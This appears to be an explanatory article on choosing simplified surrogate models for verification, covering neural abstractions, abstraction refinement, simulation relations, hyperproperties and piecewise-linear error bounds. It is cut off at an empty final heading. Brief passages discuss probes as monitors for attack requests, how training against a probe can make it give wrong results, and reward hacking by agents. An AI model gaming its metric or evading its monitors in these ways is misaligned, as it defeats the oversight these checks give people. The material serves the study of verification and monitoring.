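# Choosing simplified surrogate models because they can be verified rather than because they are accurate

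## What a surrogate model is and why people choose one they can check

A surrogate model is a simpler model that people study in place of a system they care about. Engineers have built surrogates for decades, mostly because the full model takes too long to run. People also use surrogates in safety work when they need a definite answer that no available method can get from the system directly, such as whether a tank can overflow or whether a user is asking a language model to help with a crime. A simpler model may make a definite answer possible, so people choose a model they can check, even when they could have had a more accurate one.

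*Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) does this with a water tank. The water level x changes at the rate 1.5 − √x, so the tank fills more slowly as the level rises. The level starts somewhere between 0 and 0.01, and the question is whether it can reach 2 within two units of time. A few simulated runs would suggest an answer but not settle it, because the range contains infinitely many starting levels and a computer makes small numerical errors. Flow*, an established tool for computing every state a nonlinear equation can reach, produced no result. It relies on the equation's derivatives, and the slope of √x grows without limit as x approaches 0.

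So Abate and colleagues replaced the curve with six straight pieces, which they got by training a twelve-unit neural network of a kind whose output always consists of straight segments. They added an allowance for error to each piece, and a solver proved that the true rate stays within that allowance at every level in the range. SpaceEx, a tool specialised for straight-line rules, then computed every level the simplified tank could reach, and all of them were below 2. The procedure took 49 seconds, 48 of which were spent training the network.

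This tank is simple enough to solve by hand, which makes it easier to see what the proof covers. After two units of time the level is about 1.3, so "safe" is the right answer. But the level keeps rising towards 2.25, and it passes 2 after about 5.8 units. The proof is sound for the first two units, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the tank stays safe through the sixth.

### Terms

The *real system* is the system someone wants to draw a conclusion about, as it runs in use, and the *surrogate* is the simpler model they study instead. A *piecewise-linear* surrogate, like the six-piece tank, is divided into regions, each with its own linear rule plus a constant. *Verification* means settling a stated question about a model by proof or exhaustive check, though engineers who build simulations often use the word to mean controlling numerical error instead. A model is *tractable* if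 it is simple enough for the intended check to finish using an acceptable amount of time and computing power.

*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's answers match the real system's on the questions asked, so it depends on the questions. Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025), in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation*, use y = x as a surrogate for y = sin x and point out that nobody can say how good it is without specifying a range. If an error of one per cent is acceptable, it works for angles up to about 14 degrees. At 180 degrees (π radians), it gives 3.14, but the sine is 0.

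Taylor and colleagues also hold that a surrogate always has strictly lower fidelity than the model that generated it, since it contains no information beyond that model's sampled outputs. That seems right for information in general, but a surrogate can still answer a particular question equally well. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) deals with surrogates that rank candidate designs, and allows one to replace the experiment exactly when it preserves the order of the candidates. A surrogate that scores every design 20 per cent too high meets that condition, so it is as good as the experiment for finding the best design.

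The *gap* is the difference between the surrogate and the real system on the question at issue, and *transfer* means that a conclusion about the surrogate is also true of the real system. For example, in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), researchers fitted a quadratic equation to observed trajectories of a two-variable system. They proved, with some margin, that neighbouring trajectories of the fitted equation draw together at a certain rate. They then bounded the fitted equation's error over the whole region and subtracted its effect from the margin, which left a proved rate for the true system. They could bound the error because they already knew the true equation and could compare it with the fitted one. They say the experiment gives no such bound for an unknown system or for noisy data.

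The same limit applies to the tank. Its equation is itself a model of a physical tank, and the theorem of Abate and colleagues connects the six pieces to that equation. Only measurement can show whether the equation describes the physical tank. Taylor and colleagues make the general point that a comparison is always with the best available description of reality, which they call the referent, rather than with reality itself.

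### Questions, class and discrepancy

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in the study of how neural networks work inside, treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate. It describes a surrogate by three choices. Researchers choose the questions they want answered, along with how much weight each question gets (μ). They choose the class of models they will admit (E). And they choose a measure of discrepancy (D), which scores how far the surrogate's answer is from the true one. The expected error of a surrogate e is then

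$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(C),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

where C is the real system with its usual inputs, q(C) is the true answer to question q, and S_e(q) is the surrogate's answer. The smallest value of L that any member of the class can reach is the *residual risk*. If it is high, nothing in the class describes the system well, however carefully anyone does the fitting. Engineers make much the same division. Giacomini and Díez (2026), in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, separate the type of approximation from the criterion that defines a good fit.

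For the tank, each question is how fast the water rises at a given level. The class is the piecewise-linear functions with few enough pieces for the available tools, which can rarely handle more than about a hundred. The discrepancy is the difference between the true rate and the surrogate's rate. The formula must use the maximum discrepancy here instead of the average, because a surrogate that is accurate at nearly every level but badly wrong at one could miss the only trajectory in which the tank overflows.

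A linear probe fits the formula as it stands. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced these probes as a way to see what each layer of a network contributes. A probe takes the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For a linear probe on a prompt of n tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the score is

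$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{T}x_j$$

where x_j holds the activations at token j and w holds the weights. The question is whether a prompt is an attack, asked over some collection of prompts. The class is all such weighted sums. The discrepancy is a classification loss, which penalises confident wrong labels. A probe makes no attempt to imitate the network's output. It stands in for a full account of what the activations contain, and reduces that account to one number.

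With a simulated environment, the real system is an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools such as email or a command line) together with the accounts, files and people it deals with. The surrogate keeps the agent and replaces its surroundings. The questions are whether the agent does something harmful in each of a set of scenarios, and the class is the environments that testers can build, reset and score. The discrepancy is harder to define. *EnvSimBench* (2026) measures only the surroundings, by testing whether a language model simulating an environment produces the right change of state and the right feedback after each action. A safety conclusion depends on whether the agent behaves the same way in the simulated and real environments, and it might not, even if every simulated file listing is correct.

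### Tractability limits the class, accuracy is about the discrepancy

People who choose a surrogate for its checkability are mostly restricting E, and within the class they still want the smallest discrepancy they can get. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares surrogates of three classes built for the same equations. It proves an error bound for each and reports how long the appropriate tool took to compute the states reachable over one second. The figures below are averages over ten runs, for the water tank and for a harder model with two variables.

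| Class of surrogate | Tank: error bound | Tank: time | Harder model: error bound | Harder model: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant | 0.22 | 0.01 s | 1.97 | 15.97 s |
| Piecewise-linear | 0.09 | 0.08 s | 0.12 | 4.41 s |
| Smooth curve | 0.07 | 4.40 s | 0.08 | 265.84 s |

On the tank, moving from a piecewise-linear surrogate to a smooth curve lowers the error bound from 0.09 to 0.07 but makes the check 55 times slower. Few people would accept that slowdown unless the result were close enough for the tighter bound to change it. On the harder model, making the surrogate too simple also slows the check. The crudest class has by far the largest error and takes longer to check than the piecewise-linear class. Edwards and colleagues attribute this to the error itself, because a wide error allowance makes the reachable states harder to compute.

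Restricting the class of surrogate models can easily raise the residual risk but cannot lower it, because the best member of a smaller set is at most as good as the best member of a larger one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report any such restriction, so that readers can treat it as an assumption rather than a finding. The advice applies in all three settings. For example, researchers use a piecewise-linear model because of the tools they have, so their choice is not evidence that the system is close to piecewise-linear.

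Time limits can also leave a verification question unanswered. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) verifies a learned surrogate of a camera-guided system within a fixed time limit that covers the simulations, the fitting and the proofs. The result for some groups of starting states is still "unknown".

### Three meanings of "checkable"

For the tank, "checkable" means provable over all cases. The solver covered every level in the range, and SpaceEx covered every trajectory from every permitted start. The six pieces with their allowance form an over-approximation, a surrogate that permits everything the equation permits and perhaps more, so a proof that the surrogate is safe also holds for the equation. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, explains why operators of power networks or data-centre cooling would want this. One bad action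 there can do damage that no later action repairs, so the chance of ever leaving the safe range matters most, and a good average is little evidence that this chance is low. Ghosh would admit a model to the control loop only if, for every action it proposes, it can either predict the result within a certified tolerance or signal that it cannot. Ghosh argues from case studies, and his or her use of "verifiable" also includes calibrated statistical uncertainty, which is weaker than proof.

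Probes are checkable in the sense that they take little compute to run and are open to inspection. The network computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only a weighted sum. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes, which are somewhat more elaborate, did better than some language-model monitors with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. The linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 parameters, few enough to print out, though readers can learn little from a list of weights on unnamed quantities alone.

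It would be easy to prove things about a linear probe, such as the highest score it can give to any activations within set limits. But people want to know whether a high score goes with an actual attack, and they can't prove that without a formal definition of an attack. They rely instead on labelled examples, which may not resemble the inputs the probe is later used on. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases used to fit or test a model and those it is later used on.

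A simulated environment is checkable because testing in it is safe, repeatable and easy to score. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, note that a filter can stop a harmful sentence, but nobody can take back an email that an agent has sent or a payment it has made. Most of the 40 benchmarks they catalogued keep the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the tools where mistakes do no real harm. On repeatability, *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a fair comparison of models needs matched conditions, though the runs themselves may differ. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates test scenarios automatically, gains precise control over each variable by simulating them. Its developers report that simulation loses the ambiguity of real settings, tool failures, and the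 conflict between finishing a task and respecting a safety rule, and they conclude that tests in real settings remain necessary.

Verification in the strict sense means proving that a claim holds in all cases. A probe's accuracy and an agent's safety record are both based on samples. They can be strong evidence, but even a thousand safe runs don't prove that the agent will be safe in a new scenario.

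### What a surrogate is not

A proxy goal is a quantity that someone optimises because the real aim is hard to measure or optimise. Edwards and colleagues wanted networks with the smallest possible maximum error, but gradient-based training is poorly suited to minimising it, so for two of their three classes they minimised the mean squared error instead. Here the mean squared error is the proxy goal and the network is the surrogate. The substitution did little harm because a solver checked the maximum error afterwards. Without such a check, the result can be reward hacking, which Li and colleagues describe as an agent scoring well on the metric without meeting the objective. A surrogate can also become a proxy goal. For example, a developer who trains a network until a probe stops firing is optimising the probe's score, and may end up with a network on which the probe gives wrong results.

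Some people simplify the system they deploy. If a bank replaces a neural network with a ten-line scoring rule, a proof about the rule applies directly to the system the bank uses. The case is less clear when the simple model is one part of a larger system. Ghosh describes a reduced model of air temperature that helped control the cooling of a research data centre. The model was in use, but people wanted a conclusion about the air in the room.

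Many surrogates exist only to save time. In *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*, Esposito and Picchiami (2022) estimated the average error of a controller that regulates the water level in a pumping system. Direct simulation took about six hours and 60,610 runs, and gave 0.147. They also fitted a standard regression model to 1,000 runs, spent 26 minutes estimating its error on fresh runs, and used it to make about 82,000 predictions in four seconds. This method gave 0.148 and took about 32 minutes in total. The model was useful for its speed, and nobody had to reason about its form. Their "formal certification" is a statistical guarantee about an average, so it does not rule out a large error in an individual case. The final error bound also cannot be tighter than the surrogate's own average error, here about 1.1 per cent, however many predictions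 are added.

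## Which conclusions carry over from a simplified model

The safety proof for the six-piece tank carries over to the tank's equation because the surrogate is an over-approximation. Abate and colleagues point out that a failure would not carry over in the same way. If SpaceEx had found a trajectory that overflows, that trajectory might have been one of the extra ones the error allowance lets in. The failure would then have been *spurious*, a false alarm caused by the simplification.

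Failures found in an under-approximation carry over to the real system, because the real system can do everything the surrogate does. Finding no failure does not prove that the real system has none, because the surrogate leaves out some of its behaviour. For example, a log of past runs is an under-approximation. A crash in the log shows that the system can crash, while a log without crashes supports at most a statistical bound on how often it does. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, describe both over-approximation and under-approximation as ways to keep the error one-sided.

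Many surrogates leave out some of the real system's behaviour and add behaviour it doesn't have. A curve fitted to data usually runs too high in some places and too low in others. A simulated environment may leave out real tool failures and also return responses that no real tool would give. A surrogate like this can appear safe when the real system would fail, or show a failure that the real system would never have. No conclusion carries over unless someone has measured or proved a bound on the difference between the surrogate and the real system.

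### A machine with four states

Suppose a machine starts in state s1, moves to s2 and stays there. It also has a state s3, which leads to an unsafe state s4, where the machine would remain. No step leads into s3, so the machine never reaches s4.

Merging s2 and s3 into one state, m, makes the model smaller. Clarke and colleagues use existential abstraction, a rule under which a merged state can do whatever any of its members can do. So m can stay where it is, as s2 does, or move to s4, as s3 does. The surrogate therefore contains the path s1, m, s4, and a checker reports a failure. The machine cannot follow that path, because it enters m at s2 and the step to s4 starts from s3. Splitting m into s2 and s3 again removes the false alarm.

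A *simulation relation* shows that a surrogate is an over-approximation without anyone having to list all the runs. (The term has nothing to do with running a computer simulation.) It pairs states of the real system with states of the surrogate, and each pair has to meet two conditions:

1. The two states agree on every fact that the question mentions, such as whether the state is unsafe.
2. For every step the real system can take from its state, the surrogate can take a step from its own state that leads to another pair.

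Every starting state of the real system must also have a partner among the surrogate's starting states. The surrogate can then match any run of the real system step by step. In the example, s1 and s4 are each paired with themselves, and s2 and s3 are both paired with m. The surrogate's step from s1 to m matches the machine's step from s1 to s2, and the other steps are matched in the same way. Merging s3 with s4 would break the first condition, because only one of them is unsafe. The relation doesn't work in reverse, because the surrogate can go from m to s4 but the machine can't go from s2 to s4.

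Checking each step also takes less computation than comparing whole runs. In *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, Girard and Pappas (2007) note that for systems with finitely many states, the time to check a simulation relation grows only polynomially with size, while checking directly that one set of runs contains another takes much more computation.

A simulation relation preserves more than claims that nothing bad happens. Clarke and colleagues use a theorem that covers any claim about what happens on all runs, written in a logic called ACTL*. If such a claim is true of the surrogate, it is also true of the original system. One of their examples is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, with the claim that it always turns red again. If green and yellow become a single state called "go", the surrogate can stay in "go" forever. The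 result is another false alarm, because the claim fails for the surrogate even though it is true of the light.

The theorem does not cover claims that something is possible. An over-approximation might contain a path to a safe shutdown that the real system lacks, so it cannot show that an operator can shut the real system down.

Whether a conclusion carries over also depends on what the model counts as a step. In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, Jaeger and Hardin (2009) specify an airlock whose two doors must never be open together. They write a malicious implementation in which the operation that opens the first door also opens the second, waits, and locks it again. The B method, a widely used system for developing software with proofs, accepts this implementation because it compares states only before and after each operation. The proof is correct about those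 states, but both doors are open during the operation.

### Using a false alarm to improve the surrogate

The four-state machine was easy to repair because it is small enough to work through by hand. Clarke and colleagues automated this kind of repair in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). Their program builds a coarse surrogate from the conditions that appear in the design, then checks it. If the surrogate is safe, so is the design. If the check finds a failure, the program replays the failing path on the design, tracking which real states are possible at each point. In the example, it starts with s1, finds that only s2 is possible when the path reaches m, and then finds no step from s2 to s4. It therefore splits m to separate s2 from s3, which had made the step to s4 look possible. Then it checks the new surrogate and repeats the process as needed.

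With four states, the split gives back the original machine, so the surrogate is no smaller. The method is useful when m contains millions of states and the program can leave most of them together. There are usually many ways to split a state, and Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split with the smallest surrogate is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They use a quick method that gives a good enough split instead.

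A program that checks a simplified surrogate and refines it when needed found a subtle error in a Fujitsu chip design that two existing checkers had failed to verify. The design has about 500 latches, each storing one bit, so it could have up to 2^500 states. The program simplified away 144 variables and refined the surrogate three times before it found the error. A failure in an over-approximation does not by itself prove that the design has an error, but the program replays each failure on the design before reporting it, so this error was real.

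For a finite design, the loop must end, because a finite set of states can be split only so many times. A tank has infinitely many possible levels, so a similar loop could go on forever. Replaying is harmless on a chip design, but to replay an AI agent's harmful action outside its simulated environment, testers would have to let the agent act on real accounts, which they often built the simulation to avoid.

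The general theory behind these methods dates from 1977, when Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out *abstract interpretation*, a way to analyse computer programs by tracking a description that is certain to include every value a variable can take. For example, if x is either −1 or 1, an analyser that stores only ranges records "between −1 and 1". Because that range includes 0, the analyser warns that 1/x might divide by zero. A finer description that kept the two values separate would avoid this false alarm.

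No choice of description gets rid of false alarms for every program. The online overview *Abstract Interpretation* gives the reason, which is that the underlying problem is undecidable: no algorithm can answer it correctly in all cases. Tools with few or no false alarms do exist for particular families of programs, and industry uses them. (The overview calls a false alarm a false positive. Clarke and colleagues call it a false negative, because for them a positive result means that the system passed.)

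### When the outputs are close but not equal

Exact matching suits chips better than physical systems, where it would count temperatures of 20.01 and 20.00 degrees as different. Girard and Pappas therefore allow the outputs to differ by up to a fixed distance δ. In an *approximate simulation*, paired states have outputs at most δ apart, and for every step of the real system the surrogate has a step that leads to another such pair. An *approximate bisimulation* also requires the real system to have such a step for every step of the surrogate.

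A safety conclusion carries over to the real system if the surrogate always stays more than δ away from the unsafe region. Suppose the pressure in a vessel must stay below 10 bar and δ is 0.5. If the surrogate always stays below 9.5, the real pressure always stays below 10. If the surrogate reaches 10.5, the real pressure can reach at least 10, because in a bisimulation the real system can follow the surrogate to within 0.5. A surrogate peak between 9.5 and 10.5 doesn't settle whether the real system is safe.

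Outputs that start close can drift apart, so to get a bound that holds for all time, Girard and Pappas look for a function of the two systems' states that is never smaller than the distance between the outputs. The function must also never increase as the systems run, provided each responds suitably to the other. The outputs can then never be further apart than the function's starting value. To cover all starting states, they match each one with the starting state of the other system that gives the function its smallest value, and take the largest of these values as δ.

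Girard and Pappas tested this on a linear system with 100 variables. Computing its reachable states directly took 51 seconds and showed that it was safe. A surrogate with six variables took less than a second, but its δ was too large to rule out a failure. With ten variables, the whole procedure took about four seconds and proved the system safe. They point out that a system that stays further from the unsafe region can tolerate a larger δ, and so a simpler surrogate. The method therefore saves the least time on systems with a small safety margin, which are often the ones people most want to check.

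The errors also add up if someone simplifies a surrogate again. If the first surrogate is within 0.5 of the real system and the second is within 0.3 of the first, the second may be as much as 0.8 from the real system.

Engineers have long reduced large systems to small ones, but mostly without an error bound that would allow a safety proof. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*, explain that the standard methods usually assume the system starts from zero, whereas a safety question covers a set of starting states. They bound the errors due to the starting state and the inputs separately, then add the two bounds. This let them reduce systems of around a thousand variables to tens of variables and still determine whether they were safe. An earlier method measured the starting-state error by simulating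 the system from every corner of the starting set. A box in n dimensions has 2^n corners, so with 100 variables that could mean about 10^30 simulations.

*Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations* (Nadali, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) learns the relation from data. It trains one neural network to represent the relation between two systems and another to translate control inputs from one to the other. If the networks meet a set of conditions, the systems' outputs stay within a chosen distance of each other for all time, so a controller designed for the first system also works on the second to within that distance. The method needs simulators of both systems but not their equations. It also needs a limit on how sharply each system's response can change when its state or input changes slightly. If that limit is unknown, Nadali and colleagues suggest estimating it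 from samples, but an estimate that is too low could make the guarantee false.

### Why confidentiality can fail

So far, every safety claim has been about single runs, each of which either reaches an unsafe state or doesn't. Confidentiality instead depends on how runs compare with each other. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give a small example in *Hyperproperties*. A surrogate holds a secret bit and outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, and nothing specifies which. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The real system always outputs the secret bit, which the surrogate may also do, so the surrogate is an over-approximation.

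| Secret bit | Possible outputs of the surrogate | Possible outputs of the real system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The surrogate satisfies the policy because someone who sees a 0 learns nothing about the secret, but the real system reveals the secret every time.

Let S be the surrogate's set of runs and R the real system's, with R contained in S. An ordinary safety claim is that every run belongs to some set P of acceptable runs. If S lies inside P, then so does R, because removing runs cannot create a bad one. This argument fails for the confidentiality policy, which requires that if there is a run with secret 0 and output 0, there is also a run with secret 1 and output 0, so that an observer who sees the output cannot infer the secret. The surrogate has both runs, but the real system has only the first, so it violates the policy even though each of its runs is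 also a run of the surrogate.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. One example is a mean response time below one second over all runs. Suppose a surrogate allows response times of 0.5 and 1.3 seconds, which average 0.9, while the real system always takes 1.3 seconds. The surrogate is an over-approximation and meets the requirement, but the real system breaks it. An average or a failure rate in an over-approximation is therefore a poor guide to the real system unless there is a further argument about how often each run occurs.

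Hyperproperties do carry over when removing runs can never break them. One example is observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. If this is true of every pair in S, it is true of every pair in R. But over-approximations tend to violate it because they leave choices open. The surrogate with the secret bit, for example, can output either 0 or 1 from the same start. *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) notes that open choices are useful for simplifying a model but make it hard to find intermediate models that satisfy a property of this kind.

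A malicious developer could exploit the gap. Jaeger and Hardin specify an operation that returns a list of user accounts in any order. Their malicious version returns the list in ascending order if the administrator's password comes before a guess, and in descending order otherwise. By changing the guess and repeating the request, an attacker can quickly work out the password. Each list is a correct answer, so the implementation can still be proved to meet the specification.

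A leak can also happen without a malicious developer. In *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, Attiya and Enea (2019) study a published algorithm for a stack, a list of items that several parts of a program use at once. The algorithm meets the specification of a simple stack on which each operation happens in a single instant. But a program that keeps its secret with the simple stack leaks it with the published algorithm, because the scheduler, which decides which part runs next, can make a public variable match the secret every time.

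Attiya and Enea's remedy is a stricter relation between implementation and specification. For every scheduler of the program with the real stack, there must be a scheduler of the program with the simple stack that produces the same observable runs. If the program with the simple stack then satisfies a hyperproperty under every scheduler, so does the program with the real one. The surrogate with the secret bit would fail this test, because a scheduler could always choose to output the secret. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) points out that forward simulation, the step-by-step matching Attiya and Enea use to establish their relation, does not preserve guarantees that something will eventually happen, because the specification can stay in the same state while the implementation takes internal steps, possibly forever. The traffic-light claim avoided this problem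 because each real step needed a step of the surrogate.

An exact bisimulation (δ = 0) also preserves confidentiality, because the two systems have the same observable runs. Another option is to specify the output completely, for example by requiring the account list to be in ascending order. Jaeger and Hardin consider this impractical in general, and it constrains only what the specification describes. In one of their examples, the specification requires the result to depend only on the set of accounts. The malicious version waits 10 or 20 units of time depending on the password, but the proof still succeeds because the specification doesn't mention time.

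## Piecewise-linear models of changing systems and their error bounds

A chip has finitely many states, so a program can in principle check them all. But the level in a tank or the position of a car changes continuously, and engineers describe it with a differential equation, which gives the rate of change in each state. Proving that such a system is safe means showing that no trajectory from the permitted starting states can reach a bad state, a problem called *reachability*.

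No algorithm can determine, for every nonlinear equation, whether a trajectory reaches a bad region. Mathematicians have constructed equations whose trajectories carry out computer programs, with the program's memory encoded in the digits of the variables and one region meaning that the program has halted. An algorithm that settled every reachability question would therefore settle whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. The problem is easier with a time limit, because a computer can approximate the states reachable by then to any desired accuracy if the equation is smooth enough. This settles the question unless a trajectory only just touches the bad region. The main difficulty is then computing time.

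Turing's result still applies to piecewise-linear systems, because they can simulate computers too. Abate and colleagues note that even for linear equations, methods that always give an answer exist only under strict conditions. But linear pieces take less computation than nonlinear equations. A linear equation has an explicit solution, and it keeps straight edges straight, so a box of starting states becomes a slanted box that a tool can store as a short list of numbers. A nonlinear equation bends the box. The tool has to enclose the bent shape in a simpler one, which adds extra states, and at the next step it also has to enclose the states those lead to.

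The difference is large in practice. In the linear category of ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition between verification tools, one tool solved a heat-flow model with 125,000 variables in about 20 minutes (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The nonlinear category's benchmarks include an enzyme model with seven variables and a car model with ten (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

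### Turning a curve into straight pieces

*Hybridisation* replaces a nonlinear equation, such as dx/dt = sin x for x between −π and π, with several linear ones, each for its own region. The idea is old, but Asarin, Dang and Girard (2007) made it systematic and gave a guaranteed bound on the error in *Hybridization methods for the analysis of nonlinear systems*.

1. Divide the range into regions. Eight equal pieces are each h = π/4, or about 0.785, wide.
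2. Fit a linear rule in each region. Here it is the straight line that joins the curve's values at the two ends.
3. Bound the worst error, ε. Singh, Shen and Yong (2018), in *Mesh-Based Affine Abstraction of Nonlinear Systems with Tighter Bounds*, collect formulas for this. For a smooth function of one variable, the error is at most h²/8 times the largest second derivative. For sin x the largest second derivative is 1, so ε is about 0.077. (The true worst error is about 0.070.)
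4. Add a disturbance of that size. The surrogate's rate of change may be anything within ε of the line, and it may vary from moment to moment.
5. Compute the reachable states. The tool moves the starting set forward under the first region's rule. When part of the set crosses into another region, the tool continues that part under the new rule.

Specialists call the result a *hybrid automaton*, because it combines continuous motion with discrete switches from one rule to another.

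The disturbance is what makes the surrogate an over-approximation. Abate and colleagues prove this for surrogates that are neural networks, but their proof works for any rule with a certified error bound. Suppose the original equation is dx/dt = f(x) + d, where d is an uncertainty of size at most δ that the equation already contains (zero for the sine example). Let N(x) be the surrogate's rule, and suppose that at every state x in the region of interest,

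$$\|f(x) - N(x)\| \le \varepsilon - \delta$$

Then every trajectory of the original equation within that region is also a trajectory of the surrogate dx/dt = N(x) + d′, where d′ can be any disturbance of size at most ε.

To prove it, take any trajectory of the original equation. At each moment, let d′ be the trajectory's actual rate of change minus the rate N(x) at the same state. Then d′ = (f(x) − N(x)) + d, so its size is at most (ε − δ) + δ = ε. The surrogate therefore allows d′ as a disturbance, and with it follows the original trajectory exactly.

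The proof compares two rates at the same state, not the positions of two trajectories, so it needs no time limit and doesn't require f to be smooth. The theorem applies only while the trajectory stays in the region where the bound has been certified.

### How far trajectories can drift apart

The surrogate's extra trajectories can move further from the real ones over time, and if any of them reaches a bad state, the result is a false alarm.

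Let r be the distance between a real trajectory and one that starts at the same point and follows the straight lines with no disturbance. Two effects can make r grow. The trajectories are at different states, where the true rates differ by at most L times r, L being the steepest slope of f. And the line's rate differs from the true rate by at most ε. So r grows at a rate of at most Lr + ε, and Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about differential equations, gives

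$$r(T) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{L}\left(e^{LT} - 1\right)$$

For sin x, the steepest slope is 1. The table shows the bound for three numbers of pieces.

| Pieces | ε | Drift at T = 1 | Drift at T = 5 | Drift at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.077 | 0.13 | 11.4 | 1,698 |
| 80 | 0.00077 | 0.0013 | 0.11 | 17 |
| 800 | 0.0000077 | 0.000013 | 0.0011 | 0.17 |

A bound of 11.4 is useless because the whole range is only 6.28 wide. Using ten times as many pieces makes ε a hundred times smaller, because the error is proportional to the square of each piece's width. But each extra unit of time multiplies the bound by almost three, so keeping it constant requires about 65 per cent more pieces per unit. A trajectory that is also subject to the disturbance can drift up to twice as far as the table shows.

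These are worst cases, and how close the surrogate comes to them depends on where it starts. If the real system starts at x = 0, it stays there, because sin 0 = 0. With eight pieces, the disturbance can push the surrogate away from 0, and the equation then moves it further away. By T = 5 it can be anywhere between about −2.8 and 2.8, which is most of the range. With eighty pieces, it stays between about −0.11 and 0.11.

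The real system also stays still at x = π, but there the equation pulls nearby trajectories back. If the eight pieces extend slightly past π, the disturbance can never push a surrogate that starts at π more than about 0.09 away. Grönwall's inequality gives the same bound for both starting points because L measures only how steep f is, not whether trajectories separate or converge.

The water tank is an extreme case because √x has no steepest slope, so L does not exist and the inequality gives no bound. But the theorem still applies, and it helps that the tank's slowing rate of filling draws trajectories together.

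### The price of more variables

Eight pieces are easy to handle, but an equation with seven variables needs eight along each axis, which makes 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, boxes. Matching the function at the corners takes even more pieces, because a box in seven dimensions has 128 corners and a linear rule plus a constant can match arbitrary values at only eight of them. Singh and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to cut each box into simplices, the higher-dimensional equivalents of triangles. This gives 5,040 simplices per box and more than ten billion in total.

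The pieces are also less accurate with more variables. For the same spacing h and the same limit on curvature, the error formula gives h²/8 in one dimension and about 1.5h² in seven, which is 12 times as much. Because the tools can handle only about a hundred regions, an even grid becomes unworkable well before seven variables.

A model can use fewer pieces by making them small only where the function bends sharply. Singh and colleagues keep subdividing the domain until they reach the accuracy they want. In each region they enclose the function between an upper and a lower plane, which can have different slopes. These bounds can fit more closely than a single plane with a constant error margin.

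Their method still has to process a grid of points. Hassaan, Khajenejad and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Affine Abstraction of Nonlinear Systems*, point out that the memory this needs grows exponentially with the number of variables, so they process the grid in batches. This lets them handle larger systems with limited memory, but the planes fit less closely and the calculation takes longer.

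Another way is to create pieces only where the computed trajectories go. Singh and colleagues say this scales better to many variables, though errors accumulate, and the set of states can split across several borders at once. *Scalable static hybridization methods for analysis of nonlinear systems* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2016) presents methods that fix the pieces in advance, and disagrees with some researchers' earlier claim that only creating pieces along the trajectories works.

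### Letting a neural network choose the pieces

Abate and colleagues also fix the pieces in advance, but training determines where they go. Their networks use ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear rule plus a constant. Each pattern of on and off neurons therefore corresponds to one region, and training moves the borders and adjusts the rules together as it changes the weights.

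Twelve neurons could form 4,096 on/off patterns, but most never occur, so the tank's network has only six regions. The program finds the patterns that do occur by going through the neurons one at a time and dropping any combination that no state in the domain can produce.

Training uses a finite sample of states, and the error could be larger between them. So a second program, the certifier, searches the whole domain for a state where the error exceeds the proposed bound. Abate and colleagues use a solver called dReal, which handles formulas with roots, exponentials and trigonometric functions. If dReal finds a state that exceeds the bound, they add it and some nearby points to the sample and train again. If it proves no such state exists, the bound holds throughout the domain and the theorem applies.

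The loop may never reach the desired error bound. Abate and colleagues ran it ten times for each of several networks, with a target error of 0.5 and a limit of 300 seconds. It succeeded every time on models of a jet engine and a steam governor. On a harder model called Exponential, which contains an exponential inside a sine, it succeeded in only half the runs with the smallest network.

The networks also needed far fewer pieces than an even grid. For the jet engine, which has two variables, 32 triangles gave an error bound of 0.33, while a network with an average of 27 regions gave 0.077. The comparison somewhat favors the networks, because the grid's bound comes from a general formula like the one above, which can overstate the error, while a solver checked the network's bound against the actual equation.

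The grid also improves more predictably. Its error bound fell by a factor of four each time the number of triangles quadrupled, reaching 0.083 with 128 triangles. The networks' bound fell only from 0.11 to 0.058 as the number of regions rose from 9 to 61. Abate and colleagues accept that a fine enough grid would eventually be more accurate, but say it would be too large for SpaceEx.

### When the surrogate is worth building

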